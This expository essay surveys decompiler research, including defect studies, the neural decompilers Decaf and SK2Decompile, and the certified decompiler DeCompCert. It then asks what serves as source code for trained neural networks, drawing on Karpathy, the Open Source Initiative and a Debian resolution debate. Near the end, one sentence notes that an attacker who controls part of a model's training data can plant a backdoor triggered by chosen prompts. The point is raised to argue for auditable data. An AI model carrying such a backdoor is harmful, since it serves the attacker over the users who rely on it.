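Dramko and colleagues studied what decompilers get wrong besides names and types. They compared 235 pairs of original and decompiled functions from open-source C projects, with the decompiled versions produced by Hex-Rays, Ghidra, RetDec and angr. They counted a difference as a defect if it changed the code's behaviour or made the code unlike what C programmers normally write. They ignored ordinary style differences, such as bracket placement.

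This gave 15 top-level categories of defect and 52 categories in all, with more than a thousand instances. Wrong names had their own category, but the researchers didn't mark each instance because there were so many. They then asked what it would take to repair each kind of defect.

| What the repair needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the binary | Replacing an address with the text stored there |
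| The binary and correct types | Turning address arithmetic back into a named field of a record |
| A rule of thumb | Removing a variable that the program sets once and reads once |
| Knowledge of other programs | Replacing 2 with `ERR_INTERNAL_PTR` |

Repairs that need only the binary were rare, apparently because decompilers already make most of them. Rules of thumb work fairly often. One is that a variable that a decompiled function sets once and reads once has no counterpart in the source, which was true of 85.9% of such variables. Another is that a function returns nothing if no other function uses its result, which held 76.1% of the time. The researchers needed the original source to measure both figures.

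The decompilers also differed widely in accuracy. On a sample of 25 functions, Ghidra produced 2 expressions that behaved differently from the original, Hex-Rays 9, RetDec 28 and angr 52. The sample is too small for a firm ranking.

Decompilation worked much better for Java than for C. In 25 functions from one Java decompiler, Dramko and colleagues found only problems with type conversions and some mostly subtle errors, which they attributed to bugs in the decompiler. Java compilers usually produce bytecode, which consists of instructions for a virtual machine. Bytecode files keep the names and types of classes, fields and methods because the virtual machine uses them to link the files. Java therefore decompiles better mainly because its compiler discards less information.

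### Names that the binary does not contain

To train a model to suggest names, researchers compile a large amount of open-source code, decompile it, and match each placeholder such as `v3` with the name in the source. The model learns to give high probability to the names that programmers chose in similar code. If a variable in a new function starts at zero, rises by one on each pass through a loop and selects an item from a list, the model will probably suggest `i` or `index`.

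A little probability theory shows where such a name comes from. Let P(s) be the probability that somebody would write the source text s, and let b be a binary. With a fixed compiler C, the probability that b came from s is

P(s | b) = P(s) / (the sum of P(s′) over every s′ with C(s′) = b)

if C(s) = b, and zero otherwise. For two sources that both compile to b, the sum cancels:

P(s₁ | b) / P(s₂ | b) = P(s₁) / P(s₂).

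The binary rules out every source that would compile to something else, but it doesn't help to choose among those that remain. In the function that calculates trim for a window, the input could be called `width` or `n` without changing either instruction. If a model chooses `n`, that is a guess based on how often programmers write `n` in similar code. Running the program won't show whether the guess is wrong.

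### Neural decompilers

Neural decompilers use language models to write the whole function, including its names, types and control flow. In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) trained a model on about 1.35 million pairs of Ghidra's output for a stripped function and the function's original source. Their system writes 32 versions of a function, compiles them and discards any that fail. If a version compiles to the same bytes as the target, the system picks it. Otherwise, a second model compares the machine code and picks the version most likely to behave like the target.

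The table gives results for stripped functions compiled with GCC at `-O2`. The functions come from ExeBench, a public collection of C functions with tests. LLM4Decompile and Idioms are earlier neural decompilers. The last column is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the decompiled text into the original, as a percentage of the longer text's length.

| | Passes the tests | Recompiles to the same bytes | Distance from original text |
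|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | 24.0% | 14.1% | 61.2% |
| Idioms | 26.0% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
| Decaf, one version | 59.1% | 38.0% | 59.2% |
| Decaf, best of 32 | 83.9% | 70.9% | 55.5% |
| Ghidra with missing declarations added | 80.3% | 40.8% | 70.7% |

Decaf passes the tests only slightly more often than Ghidra does once Ghidra's output includes the declarations it needs to compile. Decaf has a larger advantage in how closely its output resembles the original source. On average, its text still differs greatly from the source, although seven in ten functions recompile to the same bytes. The tests may also miss some errors.

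One test function takes a number called `size` and stores two of its factors in an array. Decaf's top choice did the same calculation but named the function `get_shape`, called the number `area`, and stored the factors as `cols` and `rows` in a made-up `image_t` record, although nothing in the original concerns images. A record of two integers and an array of two integers can compile to identical code, so the made-up record did not change the program's behaviour.

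LLM4Decompile's version of the function was short and easy to read, but it left out the check that the two numbers multiply to `size`. Given 7, the original stores 7 and 1, while this version stores 3 and 2. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) also finds that leading models often write plausible code that fails its tests, and it treats choosing among candidates as a separate stage. Decaf's results suggest that this stage is worthwhile, since 88.3% of functions had at least one correct version among the 32 candidates.

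Choosing well among the candidates depends on knowing the compiler. When Shypula and colleagues recompiled the candidates with Clang instead of GCC, the pass rate fell from 83.9% to 70.5%, and no candidate matched the original bytes. Surprisingly, the model's first attempts passed less often when the binary still had its names (53.8%) than when it didn't (59.1%). The researchers suspect that the model relied too heavily on the function's name and too little on its code.

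General-purpose models can decompile too. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 the output of an ordinary decompiler and used an automatic checker to try to prove that the model's rewritten functions matched the originals. The checker succeeded for 56.5% of unoptimized functions and 46.2% of those compiled at `-O2`. These figures understate how many functions matched, because the checker often fails to prove that two functions are equivalent when they are.

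GPT-5.5 had memorised the record types of the C standard library, so it could write out a complete record even when the function used only part of it. But familiarity also caused errors. One original function called `gap_get` to fetch an item from a hash table. The model replaced the call with a direct lookup in an array named `entries`, which looks natural but skips the checks that `gap_get` makes. It made this error even though the call was plainly visible in the decompiled code.

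*SoK* makes the broadest comparison, testing eight methods on 45,000 binaries made from 500 C functions, across nine processor types and five optimization settings. The best method produced code that passed the tests for 58% of the binaries, and the next best did so for 35%. Stripping the names had little effect on whether the top methods' code worked. The functions came from ExeBench, which is older than the models, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers.

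*SoK* also tested language models on 50 C functions and on translations of them into five other languages. The models recovered working C for 47% of the C functions, but working code in the original language for 1 to 13% of the translations. Many of the C++ and Rust failures compiled but had the wrong inputs or outputs, so the tests couldn't call them. With one round of compiler feedback, asking for C instead of the original language raised the success rate from 12% to 27% for C++ and from 11% to 29% for Fortran. *SoK* attributes the gap to tools and models centred on C.

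Whole programs are harder to recover than single functions. Liu and colleagues grouped 240 test functions into eight source files, compiled them into 640 binaries, and used language models to repair the output of five decompilers. The best combination of decompiler and model reproduced the original program's printed output exactly in only 1.2% of cases. Each file contained an average of 30 functions, so there were many places where an error could occur.

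### Keeping the information at build time

A compiler could save some of this information so that nobody has to guess it later. Engel and colleagues do this with a file format called ELLF. In an ordinary binary, the same number might be an address or a quantity. Anyone who inserts an instruction has to update the addresses of everything that moves and leave the quantities unchanged. No procedure can tell the two apart correctly in every binary, but the build tools have information about which numbers are addresses while they are building the program.

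ELLF records which bytes are instructions, which values are addresses, where functions begin and end, and how memory divides into separate objects. It leaves out names and the structure of the source so that companies can release software in this format without revealing their source code. Engel and colleagues tested it on 198 C and C++ programs by converting each binary to assembly language, the readable form of machine code, and rebuilding it. All but one of the rebuilt programs passed their tests, and the one failure came from an unusual way of merging data that their tool doesn't yet handle.

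The extra information made the binaries 27% larger, compared with 158% for full DWARF debug information, and compilation took 57% longer. So build tools discard much of this information by convention rather than necessity. Keeping it doesn't help with malware or with old software already compiled without it.

Developers who train a network have no plan of the finished network to save in this way.

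### Learning without originals

Learned recovery has a similar problem, because it needs original programs to train on. Shypula and colleagues could make 1.35 million training pairs by compiling and decompiling functions that people had already written. Someone could train a million neural networks but would have no programs to pair with their weights. An older method that Abusabha and Hwang describe uses no neural network, but it also needs human-written code. It combines pieces of that code to search for source code that compiles to the target bytes, and it works only as well as its collection covers the target.

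Researchers can make pairs of programs and networks by compiling the programs into weights, but a model that learns from those pairs may do badly on networks trained by gradient descent. Decaf's accuracy dropped after a much smaller change, from one C compiler to another.

In the formula for P(s | b), P(s) is the probability that somebody would write the source code s. Nobody writes the source code of an ordinary trained network, so there are no past examples to estimate this probability from. An analyst can still prefer a short program, or one with familiar names, but has no original source code to check how often that preference leads to the right answer.

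## When is a decompilation of ordinary software correct?

When Decaf decompiled a function that splits a number into two factors, it used names that refer to the rows and columns of an image. The names are wrong, but the calculation is the same. Whether this counts as a correct decompilation depends on the standard, and researchers use several. In the table, P is the original source code, P′ is the recovered program and C is the compiler.

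| Standard | Condition | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | P′ = P | Nothing |
| Same binary | C(P′) = C(P) | Names, comments and how the source expresses each step |
| Same behaviour | P′ and P give the same output on every valid input | The instructions as well |
| Same test results | P′ and P give the same output on every tested input | The outputs on untested inputs as well |

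Only the "same text" standard requires a copy of P. An analyst can check the others by compiling P′ and comparing the result with the binary, or by running both.

### Matching the text or the binary

No decompiler can always reproduce the original source code, because different source texts can compile to the same program. Java decompilers come fairly close. Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2019), in *The Strengths and Behavioral Quirks of Java Bytecode Decompilers*, tested eight of them on 2,041 classes, the units that make up a Java program. Ignoring variable names, the output of the best two decompilers differed from the original by about five edits for every 100 elements of its grammatical structure, and many classes needed no edits.

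Researchers often score how similar the recovered text is to the original, but a high score doesn't show that the program is correct. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2025), in *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers*, give an example in which the original function goes through a list, scores each item and returns the highest score. A model's version uses a single variable, `match`, for both the current score and the best so far, so it always returns the score of the last item. CodeBERTScore, a common similarity measure, gives the wrong function 0.905, where 1 is a perfect match. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) examined such measures on the output of a language model trained to decompile. Even the best measure predicted correctness only weakly.

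The "same binary" standard avoids this problem. *A Neural-based Program Decompiler* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses it to define the task: given C(P), find a P′ such that C(P′) = C(P). Video game enthusiasts call this matching decompilation, and according to GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, they have done it for all of *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*.

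A match between the recompiled binary and the original is easy to check by comparing the files byte by byte. It is also strong evidence that the decompilation is correct, because identical binaries do the same thing on every input, including untested ones. CFR, a Java decompiler, produced working code for 1,713 of the 2,397 class files that Harrand and colleagues could test. Of these, 1,114 recompiled to the original bytecode apart from the order of a table of constants, so the researchers did not have to rely on tests for them.

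A failure to match is much weaker evidence of an error. The recovered program may be correct but use a different register, or the analyst may have used the wrong compiler, as when Shypula and colleagues recompiled Decaf's candidates with Clang. Much decompiled code does not compile at all. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 30 to 50% of Hex-Rays output recompiled, compared with less than 6% of output from other decompilers.

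A match also leaves much about the source undetermined. Either version of the window-trim function would count as a perfect decompilation of the other. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis therefore says a good match should also look like something a developer of the period might have written, without odd code that exists only to trigger a compiler quirk.

The two window functions have slightly different meanings in C, because only the one that uses `int` has undefined behaviour when the width is very large. So a match establishes what the recompiled program will do, but the rules of C may not define what the source code does on some inputs.

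### Why nobody can check equivalence in general

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. For a decompilation, the natural choice is the set of all valid inputs, but no procedure can decide equivalence on that set for every pair of programs.

A procedure that could tell whether any two programs behave the same could also tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program Q, we can write one program that runs Q, throws away its output and then prints 1, and another that just prints 1. These two behave the same exactly when Q eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

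Turing's result rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but people can still determine whether many particular pairs are equivalent. The window function takes one 32-bit number, so it has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer that tests a billion a second would finish in under five seconds. With two such numbers it would need almost 600 years, and a function that accepts text of any length has infinitely many inputs. *SLaDe* (Armengol-Estapé, Woodruff and colleagues, 2023) points out that testing guarantees equivalence only if the set of inputs is finite and the tests cover all of it.

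Another way around the problem is to use a checker that misses some equivalent programs. Dramko and colleagues built one called codealign, which pairs up instructions from two functions. It treats two instructions as equivalent if they perform the same operation on equivalent values under equivalent conditions. Codealign is sound, meaning that two functions it matches completely are equivalent, but incomplete, meaning that it can miss functions that reach the same answer by different calculations. It also shows where two functions differ. In the list example, the loop and the memory handling match, but the comparison of scores does not.

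### What tests catch and miss

Most studies of decompilers rely on tests. Harrand and colleagues ran each Java project's own tests on the decompiled and recompiled code. The best decompiler, Procyon, produced code that passed for 78% of the class files that the tests covered.

In a study of Java decompilers, researchers used the term "deceptive decompilation" for output that compiles but behaves differently from the original. It can do more harm than code that fails to compile, because nothing warns the reader. Every decompiler they tested produced some, from 21 class files for Fernflower to 142 for Jode.

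In Bukkit, a library for game servers, one method stores a server in a shared field called `Bukkit.server` after checking that the field is still empty. The decompiler JADX shortened `Bukkit.server` to `server`, which inside this method is the name of the value that the caller passes in. The decompiled method therefore checks the new server instead of the field, and because the new server isn't missing, the method stops with an error the first time anyone uses it. Eleven tests failed as a result. In another case, the decompiler Procyon left out a type conversion, so a method that should have called a different version of itself called itself forever.

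The definition of deceptive decompilation is a little broad. When CFR and Procyon detect that they can't decompile a method, they may replace its body with a statement that raises an error and a comment that explains the problem. The result counts as deceptive because it compiles and behaves differently from the original, but it is unlikely to deceive anyone who reads the comment.

The tests caught the error in Bukkit, but a wrong program can also pass its tests. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, discuss a function from ExeBench called `decode6`. It returns the position of a numbered item in a layout made of bands, each six columns wide except the last, which can have a different width. None of the function's ten tests reaches the last band.

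The neural decompiler SK2Decompile used one variable both for the usual width of six and for the width of the last band. Its version passed all ten tests. But for item 100 in a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the original returns the position (12, 6), while the recovered function returns (8, −2), which is outside the grid. The two functions agreed on 70 of 100 generated inputs. A model made the same kind of mistake in the list example, merging two variables that the programmer had kept separate.

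Liu, Raff and Micinski looked for more cases by fuzzing, which means running a function on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Across eight decompilation systems, 4.9% of the recovered functions that passed all their supplied tests gave a different result from the original on some other input. For one system it was 13%.

Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, found a similar rate, 4.5%, with a different method. Their tool, SymDec, uses symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and records the conditions under which a program takes each path. A solver then looks for an input that would make the original and recovered programs give different outputs, and SymDec runs both on that input to confirm the difference. Fuzzing found differences in only 2.4% of the same functions.

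One of their examples is a function that checks whether a requested piece of data lies within a block of memory. The recovered version adds the starting position to the length and compares the sum with the size of the block. This works unless the sum is too big for 32 bits. If the start is 4,294,967,290 and the length is 6, the sum wraps around to 0, and the function accepts a request far outside the block. Tests could easily miss this input, which an attacker might look for.

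Both error rates are minimums, because the checks can miss differences. Hu and colleagues report "no difference" only for inputs within the sizes they modelled, and only when the search finishes.

Changes that help decompiled code compile can also make it less accurate. Liu, Raff and Micinski used language models to clean up Ghidra's output on functions from GitHub libraries. The strongest model raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original on every generated input fell from 74% to 62%. Ghidra marks what it can't determine with visible placeholders, and the models tended to replace these with invented fields, types and function calls. In a separate test on functions with known security flaws, up to a tenth of a system's output no longer crashed where the original did, so an analyst who searched that code for the flaw would not find it.

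Outside research, analysts often cannot run tests. Dramko and colleagues note that decompiled code usually refers to functions and variables the analyst doesn't have, that software without source code rarely comes with tests, and that testing even part of a malware program requires running malware.

### How DeCompCert builds and checks a program

In November 2026, Priya and colleagues described DeCompCert, a decompiler for CompCert's output that comes with a computer-checked proof. CompCert compiles C through a chain of intermediate languages, each closer to the machine than the one before, and its developers have defined mathematically what programs in each language do. DeCompCert works backward through this chain, from 64-bit ARM assembly to C, in nine stages.

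DeCompCert uses translation validation at six of the stages, a technique that computer scientists developed in the late 1990s for checking compilers. The technique checks each answer a tool gives, because it is hard to prove that a complicated tool always gives the right one. In DeCompCert, ordinary unproved code generates a candidate higher-level program, and a small checker called a validator accepts or rejects it. Priya and colleagues proved that any program a validator accepts has the required relation to the lower-level program. A bug in the unproved code can therefore cause a rejection, but it can't make the validator accept a wrong program.

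Many of the validators run CompCert's own compilation step on the proposed higher-level program and check that the output matches the lower-level program. CompCert's developers have proved that this step preserves behaviour, so a match shows that the lower-level program preserves the behaviour of the proposed one.

| Stage | What DeCompCert reconstructs | How it ensures correctness |
|---|---|---|
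| 1 | Single operations from groups of instructions | Exact round trip |
| 2 | Storage slots from positions in memory | Exact round trip |
| 3 | A graph of possible jumps from a list of instructions | Proved algorithm |
| 4 | Separate values from shared registers | CompCert's proved checker for register allocation |
| 5 | Expressions and statements, joined by gotos | Proved algorithm |
| 6 | General operations from processor-specific ones | Proved algorithm |
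| 7 | One variable for all the data in a function's block of memory | Round trip, allowing some proved rewrites |
| 8 | Types | Round trip, allowing some proved rewrites |
| 9 | Ordinary C expressions | Round trip, allowing some proved rewrites |

At stage 4, DeCompCert tracks which value each register holds. In the function `process`, the variables `x` and `y` occupy register `x0` at different times. When DeCompCert reaches the instruction that copies `x` from `x0` to `x19`, it records that both registers hold the same value and adds no statement to the recovered program. When the call to `compute` puts a result in `x0`, DeCompCert gives that result a new name, which makes the two variables separate again.

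The allowed rewrites are necessary because an exact match can be too strict. For the database program SQLite, seven small assignments in the recovered C differed from what the ordinary check at stage 9 requires. DeCompCert has a proved rewrite for such assignments, and the program passed an alternative check that uses it.

Several proposals can pass the same check. At stage 2, for example, DeCompCert must find the size of one part of a function's memory. CompCert rounds the total up, so a few nearby sizes give the same assembly. DeCompCert tries them from the largest down and keeps the first one that passes, whether or not CompCert originally used it.

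At the end, a single checker goes through the whole nine-step chain again to ensure that the search has not combined pieces from different attempts.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let A be the assembly program that enters stage 1, P′ the C program that DeCompCert returns, and Beh(P) the set of observable behaviours of a program P. The main theorem applies whenever DeCompCert returns a program:

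for every b in Beh(P′), there is a b′ in Beh(A) such that b′ = b or b′ improves on b.

"Improves on" has the same meaning as in CompCert's own theorem, so if the recovered program has a well-defined behaviour, the assembly has it too. The theorem uses a version of C's rules that fixes choices such as which function call in `g() + h()` runs first.

This does not yet make the two programs equivalent, because the recovered program may have undefined behaviour on some inputs. For example, dividing an integer by zero gives zero on a 64-bit ARM processor but is undefined in C. DeCompCert can recover `x / y` from a division instruction, and `x / y` will compile back to exactly that instruction, but the expression and the instruction still differ when `y` is zero.

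A second theorem therefore adds a condition. Call P′ safe if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. Then:

if P′ is safe, Beh(P′) = Beh(A).

Someone has to prove separately that P′ is safe. Priya and colleagues did this for a small program that calculates a checksum. The program takes no input, so they could check all 97 of its reachable states by computer, and they proved that both the C program and the assembly return 222. For larger programs, the condition is an obstacle. They recovered a set of small test programs without using the original function signatures, and 23 of the results passed when compiled and run. In CompCert's interpreter, which follows the rules of C strictly, 15 of those 23 got stuck or reached undefined behaviour.

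DeCompCert is consistent with the proof that equivalence is undecidable because it can fail. If its search finds nothing the validators accept, it returns no certified program. An earlier decompiler, FoxDec, also prioritized correctness, but its C version handled only a restricted set of programs and needed their function signatures in advance.

The original source code appears in neither theorem. Both compare P′ with A, and the proofs would be the same if someone had written the assembly by hand without a C version. Even at stage 7, DeCompCert does not try to find the programmer's separate variables within a function's block of memory, because CompCert has erased the boundaries between them.

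### With and without function signatures

Priya and colleagues tested DeCompCert on sixteen applications, including OpenSSL and BusyBox, totaling about 2.16 million lines of C. They divided the code into "contexts", most of which are single source files with everything they include. The results depended heavily on function signatures, which give the number and types of a function's inputs and the type of its result.

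| Information about signatures | Contexts recovered |
|---|---|
| Exact signatures from CompCert | 3,173 of 3,173 |
| None beyond the assembly | 1,874 of 3,164 (59.2%) |
| Declarations of system functions | 2,218 of 3,164 (70.1%) |
| The same, plus proposals from Hex-Rays | 2,407 of 3,164 (76.1%) |
| All methods combined, with longer searches | 2,606 of 3,164 (82.4%) |

The totals differ by nine because nine OpenSSL files contain only data, so they have no signatures to guess.

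The stages above the assembly are the same in every row. When DeCompCert isn't given function signatures, it has to guess them, because the assembly doesn't record them. A 64-bit value could be a whole number or an address, and if no caller uses a function's result, the assembly may not show the result's type. DeCompCert ranks the possibilities and tries one complete set of signatures after another. Some sets fail validation, and sometimes it reaches its limit before finding one that works. SQLite is one enormous file, and DeCompCert could not finish even its first attempt in the time allowed.

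Outside information helped most with BusyBox, a collection of small system programs. DeCompCert recovered 77 of BusyBox's 493 contexts from the assembly alone, and 304 when it also had declarations for the system functions that BusyBox calls.

The figure of 2,606 combines runs with different methods and time limits, so Priya and colleagues treat 2,407 as their main assisted result. At this scale, they measured recovery without signatures only on unoptimized code. With exact signatures, DeCompCert recovered every context from optimized code too.

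A recovered context can still have the wrong signatures. Suppose a function receives an address and only passes it to another function. DeCompCert might declare the address as an integer in both functions, and the program would be consistent enough to pass every check. The theorem would then hold for an assembly program labelled with the guessed signatures. The part of DeCompCert that reads the assembly is responsible for making those signatures fit the real program, and the proof does not cover that part.

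Recovered contexts often have incorrect signatures. DeCompCert recovered all 15 contexts of the compression library zlib, but only 3 had every signature right. Priya and colleagues also checked 1,198 recovered contexts for which they still had the necessary records, and 112 were entirely correct. These contexts were not a random sample, so the rate could differ for the rest.

The wrong signatures did not necessarily change what the programs did. DeCompCert recovered 27 of 30 small test programs without the original signatures. Of these, 23 passed their tests, and four could not be run because of problems such as C text that CompCert could not read back in. Priya and colleagues also ran 836 tests on versions of OpenSSL's cryptographic library recovered with exact signatures, and all passed. Tests are still useful because the proof doesn't cover printing the C program as text.

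### Correct programs full of gotos

DeCompCert's output is hard to read. Consider a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to `n`:

```c
int total(int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    while (n > 0) {
        sum = sum + n;
        n = n - 1;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

In DeCompCert's style, it would come out roughly like this:

```c
int total(int r1) {
    int r2;
    L5: r2 = 0;       goto L4;
    L4: if (r1 > 0)   goto L3; else goto L1;
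    L3: r2 = r2 + r1; goto L2;
    L2: r1 = r1 - 1;  goto L4;
    L1: return r2;
}
```

The gotos come from stage 5, which turns each point in the graph of jumps into a labelled statement and links the statements with gotos. Stage 8 can recognise loops, but only in a form that stage 5 never produces. DeCompCert recovered no structured loops or `switch` statements in the evaluation.

Across 45,660 functions, the recovered code had about four times as many words and symbols as the original and 17 times as many local variable declarations. Priya and colleagues also measured the distance between the decompiled text and the original on a sample of 100 functions from zlib. The median distance was 0.845 for DeCompCert and 0.691 for Ghidra, where lower is closer. Ghidra, however, does not guarantee that its output is correct. In an earlier study cited by Priya and colleagues, researchers checked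 about 93,000 functions decompiled by Ghidra and angr and found 4,515 that were wrong.

A programmer could easily turn the gotos in `total` back into a `while` loop without changing its behavior, but DeCompCert would not certify the new version as a replacement at stage 8. The decompiled code at that stage must compile back to a program built from gotos, and a `while` loop compiles to something else.

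## Does anything play the part of source code for a trained network?

DeCompCert's theorems leave out the original source code, and someone who only wants a program to behave correctly may not need it. The people who maintain the program do. They can use the C file for the window-trim function, for example, in four ways. They can compile it to make the binary. They can edit it, for instance by changing `+ 1` to `+ 2` to leave more trim to spare. They can read it to follow the steps of the calculation. It also helps show them what counts as a bug. According to the comment, there should be 1 cm to spare, so a version that returned exactly four times the width would be wrong.

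Programmers rarely have to ask which of the four jobs makes a file source code, because one file does all four. For a trained network, the jobs are split among different things.

Whoever trains a network can see all the ingredients that go into it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list these as an architecture, a dataset, an objective that measures performance, and a learning rule with its starting weights. Researchers can write all of them down exactly and record every weight and activation during training. Simon and colleagues conclude that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. If a network has source code, it should be among these ingredients or in the weights that training produces.

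### Training data

In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy likens a network's training examples and architecture to source code. He observes that for many problems, it is much easier to collect examples of the right behaviour than to write a program that produces it. Developers therefore collect the examples, sketch an architecture and let training fill in the details.

The argument rests mostly on how people work. Karpathy described teams that had split in two, with many people labelling and extending datasets and a few maintaining the training code. When a network failed on rare cases, the teams added labelled examples of those cases instead of writing code. He imagined a version of GitHub where commits would be changes to labels, and an editor that would flag images whose labels looked wrong.

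Training data can also generate the network, but reproducing the same weights also requires the architecture, the training code and its settings, the random starting weights and the order of the examples. A random seed, a number that makes a random-number generator repeat the same sequence, can reproduce the last two.

Even with the seed, an exact rerun is difficult. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that even an AI system's creators have trouble replicating its training reliably. One reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference.

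The data doesn't describe the computation. The four examples in the XOR dataset cover every valid input, yet they fit both the network that counts its inputs and the one that compares them. Examples give inputs and outputs but not the steps in between, so in that respect a dataset is more like a set of tests than a program.

Karpathy conceded that it is very hard to tell how the finished network works, and expected that developers would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. In a reply the same year, Vicki Boykis (2017) objected that the best way to understand software is to know how people wrote it and have source code one can change. Boykis also noted that Karpathy had his own students program gradient descent from scratch, which is hard to reconcile with a future in which people handle only the data. Someone who doesn't understand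 why a network fails may not know which examples to add.

Edits to data are also less predictable than edits to code. Changing `+ 1` to `+ 2` affects only the spare trim. Adding a hundred pictures and retraining can change every weight, and developers then have to test whether the network has become worse at something unrelated.

Data can partly substitute for source code in identifying bugs. If a picture is correctly labeled "cat" and the network answers "dog", the network is wrong. But Karpathy also warned that networks can silently pick up biases from their training data. A network that reproduces a biased label matches its data, so people need some other standard to call the result a bug.

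Training data determines even less about how a network should behave on new inputs. A compiler has to follow the C standard on untested inputs too, so a binary that breaks the standard's rules reveals a compiler bug. Training has no such rules. For the inputs 2 and 0, which are not in the XOR dataset, the counting network outputs 0 and the comparing network outputs 2, and the four examples in the dataset give no basis for calling either output wrong.

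### The architecture and the objective

People write a network's architecture as ordinary code, so they can read and edit it. In Karpathy's example of such an edit, someone removes half of the network's channels, which are groups of units, and retrains it. The new network runs twice as fast but works a little worse.

However, the architecture gives only the outline of the computation. Both XOR networks have two hidden units that use max(0, ·), followed by a weighted sum. An untrained network with the same architecture has random weights and gives useless answers. Someone reading the architecture might notice that two layers are connected wrongly, but couldn't tell whether training went well.

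The training objective is the closest thing to a written statement of purpose. For XOR, it is the average squared error J(θ), which is zero exactly when the network gets all four cases right. It therefore helps to identify errors, but like the data, it doesn't specify how the network should compute its answers.

Training objectives are often stand-ins for what people want. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and a false sentence can be a good prediction. A low error therefore shows that the model does well on its training objective, but not that it has no bugs.

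### The weights

A trained network's weights and architecture are enough to compute its output for any input, without the training data, the objective or the random seed. A binary describes a program just as completely, and is about as hard to read.

Karpathy first calls the weights the language of a new kind of software, whose code no person writes, and then calls the finished network a binary. He also says he tried programming directly in weights and found it hard. It is possible on a small scale, as the textbook's XOR network shows.

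The same computation can also have an enormous number of weight settings. Take a network with one layer of 32 hidden units and one output:

y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₃₂h₃₂ + c,

where each hᵢ is the activation of one hidden unit and vᵢ is its outgoing weight. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If we swap two units and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the list of weights changes but the output stays the same for every input. There are

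32! = 32 × 31 × … × 1 ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

possible orders, and each one gives a different list of weights as long as no two units are identical. With several hidden layers, the numbers of orders multiply.

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such symmetries, including reordering and rescaling. In the XOR network, we can double the weights going into h₂, so that it becomes max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), and halve the weight coming out, so that y = h₁ − h₂. The output does not change, and any other positive factor would also work. Many networks that choose between categories also use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

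This ambiguity is about as harmless as a compiler's choice of registers. An explanation is the same whether the unit that counts the inputs is first or twentieth in the list. Researchers can even undo some of the ambiguity. Han and colleagues describe methods that reorder the hidden units of one network to match those of another, separately trained network, so that the two sets of weights can be merged into a working network.

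No reordering or rescaling turns the counting network for XOR into the comparing network, because the two give different outputs for the inputs 2 and 0.

| Candidate | Generates the network | People edit it | Gives readable steps | Helps identify bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, training code and seed | In principle, with the architecture and objective | Yes, then they retrain | No | Partly |
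| Architecture | Not alone | Yes, then they retrain | Only an outline | Only design errors |
| Training objective | Not alone | Yes, then they retrain | No | Partly |
| Weights | With the architecture, they are the network | Mostly by further training | Complete, but not readable | No |

### The preferred form for making modifications

Free-software licences usually define source code as the form of a program that a programmer would prefer to modify. This definition was in use long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Under it, a company can't release a binary or deliberately garbled code and call it source. The definition directly tests for only one of the four jobs, editing, but this hardly matters for ordinary programs because the file that people edit also does the other three.

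The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For machine learning, its preferred form is a bundle with three parts:

- **Data information:** a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.
- **Code:** everything used to process the data and to train and run the system.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings that training produced.

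The initiative rejects the idea that training data is source code. It contrasts AI systems with the Linux kernel, which people wrote, developers can read and change, and anyone can reliably rebuild from source. The volunteers who helped draft the definition also judged that the code for training and data processing mattered more than the data for modifying a system.

The initiative also had a practical reason. It wanted open-source medical AI, for example, to be possible even though developers are often not allowed to share medical records. With a good enough description of the records, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. A network trained on that dataset would have different weights and might behave differently in some cases, so this is a much looser standard than recompiling a program.

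The initiative's explanation is somewhat inconsistent, because it denies that training data is source code but lists all legally shareable training data among the things people need to modify a system. In trial assessments, volunteers found that models such as Pythia, OLMo and T5 met the definition, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not.

Debian is a volunteer project that puts together a free operating system. Its guidelines require software in the main part of its collection to come with source code. In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed that a model under a free licence should not meet these guidelines if its developers had withheld the training data or the training program. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records the proposal and its eight seconders.

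Russ Allbery (2025) supported the stricter view in a message to the project's mailing list. Allbery accepts that weights are enough for some modifications, but wants source code to let people audit software and see how its developers constructed it. Weights don't show how the training data was labelled. Having only the weights also makes tampering harder to find. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a back door that makes the model respond to certain prompts in a way the attacker chose. People who have the data can at least search it for the planted examples, which is much easier than reverse-engineering the weights.

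Sam Hartman disagreed in *Proposal Alternative* (2025). In Hartman's experience, people who want to change a large language model usually fine-tune the existing one because training from scratch is so expensive, and would do so even if they had the original data. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on new examples. Hartman compared the lighter kinds to patches, the small files of changes that programmers apply to existing code. The proposal would have accepted a model with tools for further training, but only if its own developers modified it that way and were not withholding a better form.

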